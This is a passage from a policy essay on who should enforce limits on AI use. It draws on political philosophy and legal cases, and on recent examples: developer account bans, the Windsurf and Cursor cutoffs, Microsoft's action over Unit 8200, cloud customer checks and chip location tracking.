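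Arthur Ripstein, whose account of Kant supports reserving coercion to the state, resists comparing ownership to sovereignty in a later article also called *Property and Sovereignty*. He accepts that owners and sovereigns can both tell others what to do, but argues that their authority covers different things and that confusing the two kinds of authority causes harm. The distinction is harder to apply when so many people need one developer's servers that a decision about who may use them works much like a law.

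Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government*, a book based on her lectures, is about bosses' power over workers rather than owners' power over outsiders. She says government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions. It is private when those giving the orders treat them as none of their subjects' business, so the subjects have no say in them and no standing to demand that anyone consider their interests. She argues that most American workplaces fit this description. Employers cannot imprison workers, but they can fire them, which she compares to exile. Fired workers may then have to look for work under another boss with the same powers.

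An AI developer has much less control over its customers than over its staff. It does not direct their working day, and most of them can ignore it except when they use the model. But it can write the rules, change them, decide who broke them and cut off the offender's access without giving a reason. Anderson says private government is a matter of degree. Her argument also gives a reason not to rely on a developer's engineers to prevent a bad shutdown. They might be the first to see that a decision was wrong, but in the United States the company could often fire them for saying so.

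Anderson distinguishes freedom from interference, freedom as having many options, and freedom from anyone's arbitrary power. A law that restricts employers can increase all three for workers, but she does not conclude that the state should run the firms. *Envisioning Worker Voice in the Private Governments of the Twenty-First Century*, a response by the union lawyer Jaret, emphasises her point that the state helped to create employers' power by leaving them room to exercise it. As with Hale's argument, this means that a state that sets no rules about developers dropping customers has still made a choice.

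### How private protection could become a state

Nozick defended private enforcement more ambitiously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Like Locke, he began with people who have no government but have rights, including a right to punish those who violate them. He wanted to show that a state could arise from this situation without wronging anyone.

1. People band together to protect themselves, and some start selling protection as a business.
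2. These agencies fight, merge or agree to use the same judges. Customers want the agency that can actually protect them, so one comes to dominate each area. Essential Scholars (2023) notes that membership is voluntary, so Nozick sees no violation of rights in the mergers.
3. The dominant agency forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Anyone may resist an unreliable punishment, but only this agency is strong enough to do so every time.
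4. The ban leaves some outsiders unable to enforce their own rights against the agency's clients. The agency must compensate them, and the cheapest way to do so is to protect them in disputes with its clients.

After the third step, Nozick calls the agency an "ultraminimal state". *Minimal State*, an entry on Libertarianism.org, explains that the agency now has something close to final authority over the use of force but still protects only those who pay. When it also protects the outsiders, it becomes a minimal state.

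The agency owes the outsiders compensation because it has banned something that was only risky, and some of them would have judged its clients fairly. Nozick compares them to a driver with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. That driver might never have had an accident, so the people whom the ban makes safer should cover the disadvantage it causes, such as the extra cost of taking taxis.

A developer that stops running its own model owes no compensation under this principle, because it has not forbidden anyone to do anything. The principle would apply if a group of AI companies became strong enough to stop everyone else from running models that the group considered unsafe. Some of those models would have been harmless, and if a clinic had used one to read X-rays, the group would have to compensate the clinic, perhaps with free access to an approved model. The group would then be acting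 as a government and would have a government's duties to people who never signed its contract. Nozick's argument therefore gives little support to companies that want this power but would not accept those duties.

Rothbard rejected even the minimal state. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he objects that no actual state arose the way Nozick describes, so a story about how one might have arisen cannot justify existing states. He would also let rival agencies keep competing. That would be harder to accept for a dangerous AI system than for ordinary theft, because a customer whose agency found the system too risky could switch to a more permissive one, and the harm could then fall on people who had dealt with neither agency.

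### Authority that depends on doing the job well

Joseph Raz offered a test of authority that a private body can pass. Under the "normal justification thesis" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), one party normally has authority over another if accepting its directives would help the other follow the reasons that already apply to him better than his own judgement would. The directives must also be based on those reasons. Someone who accepts such an authority lets its directive replace his own weighing of the reasons, instead of counting it as one more reason.

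A biology teacher may have good reason not to help anyone make a toxin but be unable to tell which combination of facts would help. A developer whose specialists have studied the question may draw the line better than she can. If so, she has reason to treat the developer's rule as binding. This argument depends on the reasons people have, whatever they want, so it can also apply to a would-be poisoner.

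Raz's test can give a company authority over some people and not others. He wrote that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows more than the officials do. A toxicologist could make the same argument to an AI developer. A rule meant to protect the developer's market share wouldn't give it authority over anyone, because such a rule isn't based on reasons that apply to its customers. Raz later added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a religion might be one of them, even if a machine could choose better.

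A regulator also has to pass Raz's test, and might fail if it knew too little about the model. Stephen Darwall thinks the test is incomplete. A person might save more for retirement by doing whatever a financial expert told him, but this would not give the expert any right to his obedience. If Darwall is correct, a developer's expertise makes it sensible to follow the developer's rules but does not show that the developer may punish people who break them.

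### Law without a central enforcer

Some groups have kept legal order without a central body to enforce it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast criticise social scientists for assuming that law requires a government able to punish. They ask how ordinary people could enforce rules by refusing to cooperate with those who break them.

In one model, a seller trades with two buyers and sometimes gains by cheating one of them. A boycott by one buyer would not hurt enough to deter this, but a boycott by both would. Each buyer must therefore be willing to give up a useful trade when the seller has cheated only the other. They must also agree on what counts as cheating, which is difficult because each has its own idea of what the contract promised. An institution with no power of enforcement can solve this by publishing a common standard. Each buyer then has a reason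 to join the boycott, because joining shows that it still supports the arrangement and will defend the other buyer next time.

The arrangement works only if the standard is general, public, stable and open to new kinds of complaint, since otherwise the buyers could not expect it to protect them later. In *Law without the State* (2013), Hadfield and Weingast use this model to reinterpret historical cases in which people could enforce rules without waiting for a government, including medieval Iceland, the merchant guilds and the camps of the California Gold Rush. According to Econlib, they have since argued that a government cannot sustain the rule of law without a good deal of private enforcement.

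AI developers could set up something similar. An independent body might define malicious hacking and hear complaints, and every developer would then refuse to serve anyone the body found responsible. Offenders could not get around the ban by switching developers, though they could still use open-weight models. Because the developers are competitors, they would have to keep the arrangement from becoming an illegal boycott.

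By contrast, a single developer with a model that nobody can replace can punish a customer by itself, so it doesn't need to convince other firms that its rules are clear or fair. In *What’s “Private” about the Rule of Law?* (2016), Austin raises a related concern about enforcement that bypasses individual cooperation. If needing people's cooperation helps keep enforcers within the law, technology that makes cooperation unnecessary may weaken that restraint. Being able to close an account easily is useful in an emergency, but it removes the main reason Hadfield and Weingast give for expecting private enforcement to be lawful.

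### Stopping an imminent harm

Some harms happen too quickly for a court to rule or for people to agree on a common standard. John Stuart Mill wrote that self-protection is the only purpose for which people may interfere with someone's liberty "individually or collectively", so his principle does not limit defence to officials. Many legal systems likewise let anyone use reasonable force to protect themselves or another person from attack.

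This right normally applies only when the danger is so imminent that waiting for the authorities would be too late. The response must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. A developer that sees a customer using its model to disable a hospital's ventilators could block the account immediately. It could hardly justify withdrawing the model from a whole country if blocking one account would stop the attack. Once the danger has passed, the developer needs another reason to keep the account closed.

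The limits matter more when the developer acts on other people's computers. Attackers often work through machines without the owners' knowledge, so a developer that broke into the source of an attack might damage an innocent firm. It would then have to argue from necessity rather than from a right to repel an attacker. Necessity sometimes permits harm to an innocent person's property to prevent something much worse.

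Two American cases show what necessity can require. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm tied their sloop to a private dock, and the dock owner's employee cast it off. The storm wrecked the sloop and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that the family could sue because the emergency had given them a right to use the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

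*Ploof* suggests that an owner's usual right to exclude others may not apply to people in immediate danger. A hospital might make a similar argument if a developer withdrew a model during a medical emergency, although leaving a dangerous model running may be much riskier than leaving a boat at a dock. *Vincent* suggests that someone who takes a justified emergency measure can still owe compensation to innocent people harmed by it. Nozick's principle of compensation supports a similar conclusion, and an enforcer that expects to pay has a reason to check whether a smaller measure would be enough.

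### Five questions for judging a case

Advocates of public and private enforcement disagree about who should have the final word, but their arguments depend on many of the same facts. The following questions apply to ministers as well as companies. An enforcer with a bad answer to one of them may still have a good case, particularly if the danger is urgent.

1. Does the enforcer withdraw only what is its own? A developer needs less justification for stopping its own model than for disabling a copy on someone else's computer. An official who orders a shutdown is always interfering with something that belongs to others, and so needs a legal power to do it.

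2. Can those affected go elsewhere? The answer may differ between users of the same model. A translator might switch in a week, while a hospital might need a year to test a replacement. It also matters whether the enforcer is responsible for the lack of alternatives.

3. Was the rule public beforehand, and who judges the breach? People can avoid breaking a rule only if they know about it. If the enforcer also decides whether they broke it, its financial or political interest in the result counts against it.

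4. Who can reverse the decision? A customer service department that reports to the person who closed the account is a weak check. A court is a stronger one, provided that it can act before the customer goes out of business.

5. Was there an emergency? If there was, the enforcer may have been right to act before anyone else could review the decision. It should still be able to produce its evidence afterwards, show that a narrower measure would have failed and explain when the restriction will end.

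## Developers that cut off customers and rivals

When an AI developer bans a customer, it acts under a contract the customer accepted on signing up. The contract includes a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. The developer writes the policy, looks for breaches, picks the penalty and hears the appeal, so Locke's worry about people judging their own cases applies at every step.

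### From usage policy to appeal

Software does most of the searching for violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from the company's Claude models, each set to detect a particular kind of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools alongside user reports. It says that staff "may" review what the software flags, so some cases may get no human review.

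Some customers get a warning before a ban. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic counts violations across the whole account, so a company could receive a warning because of what its users typed. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and other breaches of the terms. Banned users can log in and submit an appeal form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. OpenAI also handles appeals internally.

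The developers' contracts give them broad discretion to cut off access. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow it to suspend or end a person's access "at any time without notice to you", although it promises to try to give warning before it discontinues a service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require a reason, but OpenAI can act if it decides that someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else".

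Businesses get better terms under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract without a reason, and a customer accused of a serious breach has 30 days to put it right. In the meantime, Anthropic may suspend the service if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking the rules. It may also do so without any misuse if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.

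### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table compares this with two earlier periods.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
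| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the 2024 figures, and the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans in late 2025. The campaign site No AI Lockout relays the company's figures for appeals and reversals in that period.

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in one half-year as in the one before. It does not break the total down by reason, so the cause could be more users, more fraud, better detection or stricter rules. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled. The company may have banned more innocent people as total bans rose, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

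These percentages are not error rates, because spammers who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal and some innocent users won't bother. But 42,000 reversals in six months show that appeals matter, even when the company reviews its own decisions.

Online platforms in the EU reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that they overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed to them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Many of those decisions concerned posts rather than accounts, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually strict.

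OpenAI's record is harder to judge because its *Trust & transparency* page counts government data requests and child-safety reports but gives no total for bans or appeals. Its reports under the EU Digital Services Act count some warnings as suspensions, according to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI also publishes case studies, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. These case studies explain why OpenAI acted in the cases it chose to publicise, but they do not show how often it bans the wrong people.

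### Windsurf, June 2025

Bans like these mostly concern what a customer did. Developers have also cut off companies because of who owned them or might soon own them.

Windsurf makes a coding assistant that lets programmers choose among AI models, and many of its users preferred Claude. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of the company's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and its users got Claude back.

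Outsiders could tell this was a competitive decision because Kaplan more or less said so, and the return of access under a new owner also suggests it. Nobody offered a safety reason. The shortage of computing power may have been real too, but only Anthropic could verify that.

Anthropic's commercial terms ban using Claude to build competing AI systems, and AI Central's *Access Revoked*, a newsletter article, claims that Anthropic was enforcing this ban against Windsurf. But Kaplan's explanation was about Windsurf's possible buyer, not anything Windsurf had done. The ban better fits the case of OpenAI, whose access Anthropic revoked in August 2025 after finding, according to AI Central, that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Even there, the ban is hard to apply well. Comparing a rival's model with one's own can be part of safety testing, so strict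 enforcement could shut out some of the people best able to find faults in a developer's model.

### The ownership rule, September 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and some other countries to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries. Previously, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could sign up as a Singaporean customer. The new rule prevents this.

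Anthropic cited national security, saying that a government such as China's could compel these companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude to develop military applications. The announcement also said that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American and allied companies, which include Anthropic.

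The rule therefore served both national policy and Anthropic's business. Outsiders can usually tell whether it covers a given company, because ownership is often public. This makes the rule clearer than most usage policies, but it is also crude, because it excludes Chinese-owned companies that will never train a model, such as a games studio in Singapore, along with laboratories that might.

Anthropic presented the rule as its own policy rather than compliance with a government order. A supporter of private enforcement would see an ordinary refusal to sell. A supporter of public monopoly could accept the refusal but still be uneasy that a company was deciding which foreign firms endanger the United States. Export controls exist for that purpose, and the officials who run them answer to elected politicians. Anthropic also lost paying customers because of the rule, which is some evidence of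 sincerity, but a company might gladly give up that revenue to slow future rivals.

### Cursor, August 2026

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and that OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI also decided not to supply Cursor with any future models.

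OpenAI objected to Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, and did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned distillation. AI Central reports that Musk called the practice an industry standard.

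Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were discussing a solution, so the November date might change.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason, saying that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability". It named Astra, its next model, which it was already treating as a serious cybersecurity risk. But programmers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, so the decision does little to keep the models away from Cursor's users. It could still make misuse easier to trace, because a programmer who pays OpenAI directly has an account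 that OpenAI can close.

OpenAI has a clear commercial motive, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex, and SpaceX now owns both Cursor and a rival model. Fear of distillation is also mainly a fear of competition, unless the copy loses the original's safeguards. Musk's testimony is public, but outsiders can't see the contract or OpenAI's internal discussions, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept supplying a buyer with the same history of broken contracts but no competing products.

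### Can customers go elsewhere?

The main defence of all three decisions is that the customer can use another model. If that is true, none of the decisions was coercive by Wertheimer's test.

Cursor can switch easily. It already offered several developers' models, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Windsurf was worse off because it had only days to find another source of its users' favourite model. In both cases, the rival that helped, or might have, had its own reasons. Anthropic would have refused to supply Cursor too if it had treated SpaceX as it treated OpenAI a year earlier.

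The defence is weaker where developers have the same rules. A company that Anthropic turns away because of its Chinese owners may find that other American developers do not serve China either. It could use an open-weight model, and several of the best are Chinese, but open-weight models tend to trail the frontier. Someone who wants to train a competing model on a leading model's answers has even less choice, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its service to build a competing product, and OpenAI bars business customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

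A banned individual can usually open an account with another developer the same day. Anthropic lets most banned users export their data but may restrict this depending on the violation. A business that switches developers has to rewrite its instructions for the new model and test the results, which can take far longer than the 30 days that Anthropic's contract guarantees.

### Open-weight licences

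A licence for open weights can forbid the same uses, but the developer cannot enforce it by closing the user's account. Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable-use policy that prohibits military use. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into a military chatbot. Meta said it had not authorised this, but it could do little else.

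The clause still has some use. Large companies have lawyers who read licences, and these companies would rather not build a product on a model they have no right to use. A developer can also ask a site such as Hugging Face to take down a modified copy, or it can end a known offender's licence and sue if the offender carries on.

A developer that sued to enforce the licence on its model weights would face several obstacles. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence could infringe copyright, which makes it easier to get an order stopping the offender. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, narrowed this to breaches that involve something copyright controls, such as copying. Asking a model to write malware may not qualify, which would leave only a claim for breach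 of contract. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a friend may never have seen the licence. Whether copyright protects weights at all is also unsettled, since an automated training process produces them.

No well-known court judgment has enforced an acceptable-use clause against someone running an open-weight model. Developers may have settled disputes privately, but a user with bad intentions has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Some developers don't try to restrict use through the licence. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses.

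### Remedies for a wrongful cutoff

A customer of a hosted model can claim that the developer broke the contract, but the contract limits the damages. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic, whose consumer terms cap its liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's cap is twelve months' payments or $100, so the same person could recover up to $240. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and the cost of finding a substitute, which would be the main losses for the translation agency in the earlier example. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

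The procedure can also be too slow. Anthropic's business customers must normally try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before they can go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial. Since Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice, the service may stop before the hearing can start. The terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. OpenAI's consumer terms have a narrower exception, for orders to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property. This exception is much more useful to OpenAI than to a banned user. Users can also take small claims to court, and opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. California law, which governs most of these contracts, adds a duty of good faith, but California courts rarely let that duty override a clear right to terminate.

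Competition law could matter more to a company like Windsurf. American law generally lets a business choose its customers. *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) made an exception, holding a ski company with monopoly power liable for ending a profitable arrangement with its smaller rival, apparently to harm it. A company cut off by Anthropic or OpenAI would first have to show that the developer had monopoly power, which is difficult while several developers sell comparable models. EU law also restricts refusals to supply, but only by dominant firms. An agreement between developers to shut out the same customer would be easier to challenge, because neither would need to be dominant.

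Consumers have stronger rights in Europe. EU law treats a term as potentially unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without either reasonable notice or a serious reason, so a European court might refuse to apply a term such as Anthropic's "without notice" clause. Where the Digital Services Act applies, users can also complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body. OpenAI's report under the Act covers ChatGPT, while Anthropic says only parts of Claude.ai fall within the Act.

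The independent body's decision does not bind the company, and the company might not cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and it hears disputes about social media. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases the platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed to review their decisions. Bans from AI services could raise the same problem, since the evidence is often a private conversation. In April 2026 the European Commission was considering whether to place ChatGPT under the Act's stricter rules for very large services, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Those rules would require risk assessments and outside audits but would not make the independent bodies' decisions binding.

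## Cloud providers and chip makers as enforcers

Cloud companies see less of how people use a model than its developer does, and chip makers normally see nothing after the sale. But either can cut off a whole AI developer or, as Microsoft did in 2025, part of a foreign military.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets, one Israeli-Palestinian and one Hebrew-language, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store Palestinians' phone calls. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) described a system that collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit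 a separate area of Azure. His support doesn't show that he knew what the unit would store there. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), sources in the unit said that it had used the recordings to find bombing targets in Gaza.

Microsoft did not discover this through its own monitoring. According to The New Arab, the Associated Press had reported in February on the Israeli military's use of Azure, and a dozen Microsoft employees faced dismissal or arrest after protests. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a review and pointed out that its standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

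On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers examined only the company's own financial records, internal documents and messages. These contained information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, but could not show what was in the stored files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

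Microsoft might have settled the matter by opening the files, but it would then have been searching a foreign military's intelligence archive, including the private calls of the people it was trying to protect. That would also have given every other customer a reason to worry. The promise of privacy therefore makes enforcement harder, and Microsoft needed a leak to apply its clear rule against mass surveillance.

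Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied the ministry with other products for security and military purposes. Microsoft could disable the subscriptions without shutting off anyone else.

Microsoft's action probably did not end the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, well before Microsoft acted, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. The digital-rights group EFF had also written to Google and Amazon about their human rights promises and received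 no substantive answer.

"Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote. "We are a company." On that view, Microsoft had merely chosen not to sell something, and the available facts mostly support him. The ministry had no evident right to use Azure in breach of the terms, and it could take its data elsewhere, so Microsoft's decision was not coercive by Wertheimer's test. Israel also kept its monopoly on force, since Microsoft didn't enter any buildings or seize any computers.

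The case also shows a weakness in letting only states enforce limits. When the suspected offender is a state agency, its own government has little reason to act. Another government might have jurisdiction over the data centre, but using it could cause a diplomatic dispute. Microsoft could act without causing one. However, it relied on evidence that outsiders cannot examine, and no court first ruled on whether the unit had broken the terms. A company with this power can also refuse service to a health ministry for bad reasons, and the contract may protect the ministry no better than it protected the unit.

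### Making cloud companies check their customers

Proposals to use cloud companies as regular enforcers would replace decisions like Microsoft's with rules set in advance. Heim and colleagues modelled their proposal on the rules for banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and for airlines, which must refuse certain passengers. A cloud company would verify its largest customers' identities, record how much computing they use, and compare those records with what the customers have told regulators.

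If the law required a developer to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a cloud company could refuse to supply enough computers until the developer showed that it had given notice. If the developer claimed to be training several small models, the company could check whether its pattern of use fit that claim. If the law also required approval, the company could pause a job that went over the approved amount. The proposal also includes milder measures, such as reducing a customer's computing power or stopping one job.

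Cloud companies normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so the proposal is better suited to enforcing rules about the size of training runs than rules about what a model may do. Developers could also split a run between several cloud companies, which would have to share information to detect the split.

Cloud providers may also lack independence from the developers they would police. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon has to Anthropic, and Google trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that closely tied providers and developers have a strong incentive to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer moves quickly. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and possibly licences for the cloud companies themselves. Financial ties do not always prevent reporting, however, as Amazon reported a jailbreak of one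 of Anthropic's models to American officials in 2026.

In 2024 the American government had only part of the legal power this scheme needed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports when foreigners used American cloud companies to train very large models. The department could also require cloud companies to restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking. But it had no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that somebody might misuse the finished model, and it had no comparable power over American developers. Heim and colleagues called for new legislation, with clear rules on when to cut off a customer and a way for the customer to appeal.

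The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report a large training run if they had "knowledge" of it, which included being aware that one was highly probable, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The proposal rested partly on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in a copy from March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024).

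### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The department has since introduced customer checks by another route. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) issued an interim rule to close that gap. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

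Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is low for frontier AI. At about 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take roughly ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered Biden's reporting duty.

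Suppliers must find out whom a data centre serves and keep records of the data centre's customer checks. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The duty continues after delivery, because a data centre that later starts serving such customers above the limit needs a licence for chips it already has. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

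This arrangement delegates part of enforcement to private companies, which investigate customers and turn some away, while BIS sets the limit and decides on licences. A numerical limit leaves the companies less discretion than an instruction to refuse anyone dangerous would. But they still have a reason to be overcautious, because missing a Chinese owner risks a penalty while turning away an innocent customer only loses a sale. Banks with similar duties sometimes drop whole groups of customers for this reason. A cloud company in Malaysia that lost its supplier this way would have no official decision to challenge, because the supplier itself had chosen to stop dealing with it.

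The extent of the department's legal power is also uncertain. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology sent abroad, and a customer who rents a chip over the internet receives none of the hardware. The rule deals with this by attaching its conditions to the chips. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over the rentals themselves, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Lawyers also expect disputes over earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about their legality "contestable". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

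The new checks depend mainly on who owns the customer, with an exception for the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. An American developer could train a model of any size in Texas without triggering them. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers. American law has therefore moved further towards keeping computing power from China, but it has not given cloud companies the general safety role that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

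### Finding a smuggled chip

Customer checks are of little use if the chips are not at their documented location. Transformer's article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Smugglers typically use a shell company to import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on. BIS has too few staff to follow many of these shipments.

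Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than light travels in half the delay.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 750 kilometres. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer but can't make it seem closer. Real networks are much slower than light, so a late answer is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, and the method needs servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

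A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, or try to extract its key and use it to answer from a computer in Malaysia. If a chip didn't answer, inspectors would at least know where to look. The method cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia would pass the test.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's version would also require chip makers to report credible information about diverted chips and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had added the Act to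 its version of the annual defence bill, and the Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers without endorsing it.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or another way of monitoring exported chips, so the department would have some choice of method.

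Nvidia has begun to require some cloud companies to track its chips, although an industry group it belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable. In early November 2026, it made its Fleet Intelligence software, which records where chips are, compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to be official partners. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The software did not at the time share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government by default, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

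On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. It said it would use the software to verify chips' identity and location during BIS inspections, and would also inspect some sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company did not announce any penalties. Nvidia made these commitments under pressure from Congress, which was investigating its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

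### Whether chips should have a kill switch

Tracking can show officials that a chip is in Shenzhen, but they have no power to seize it there. A switch built into the chip could disable it remotely. This would also make smuggling less profitable, since buyers would pay less for hardware that might stop working at any time.

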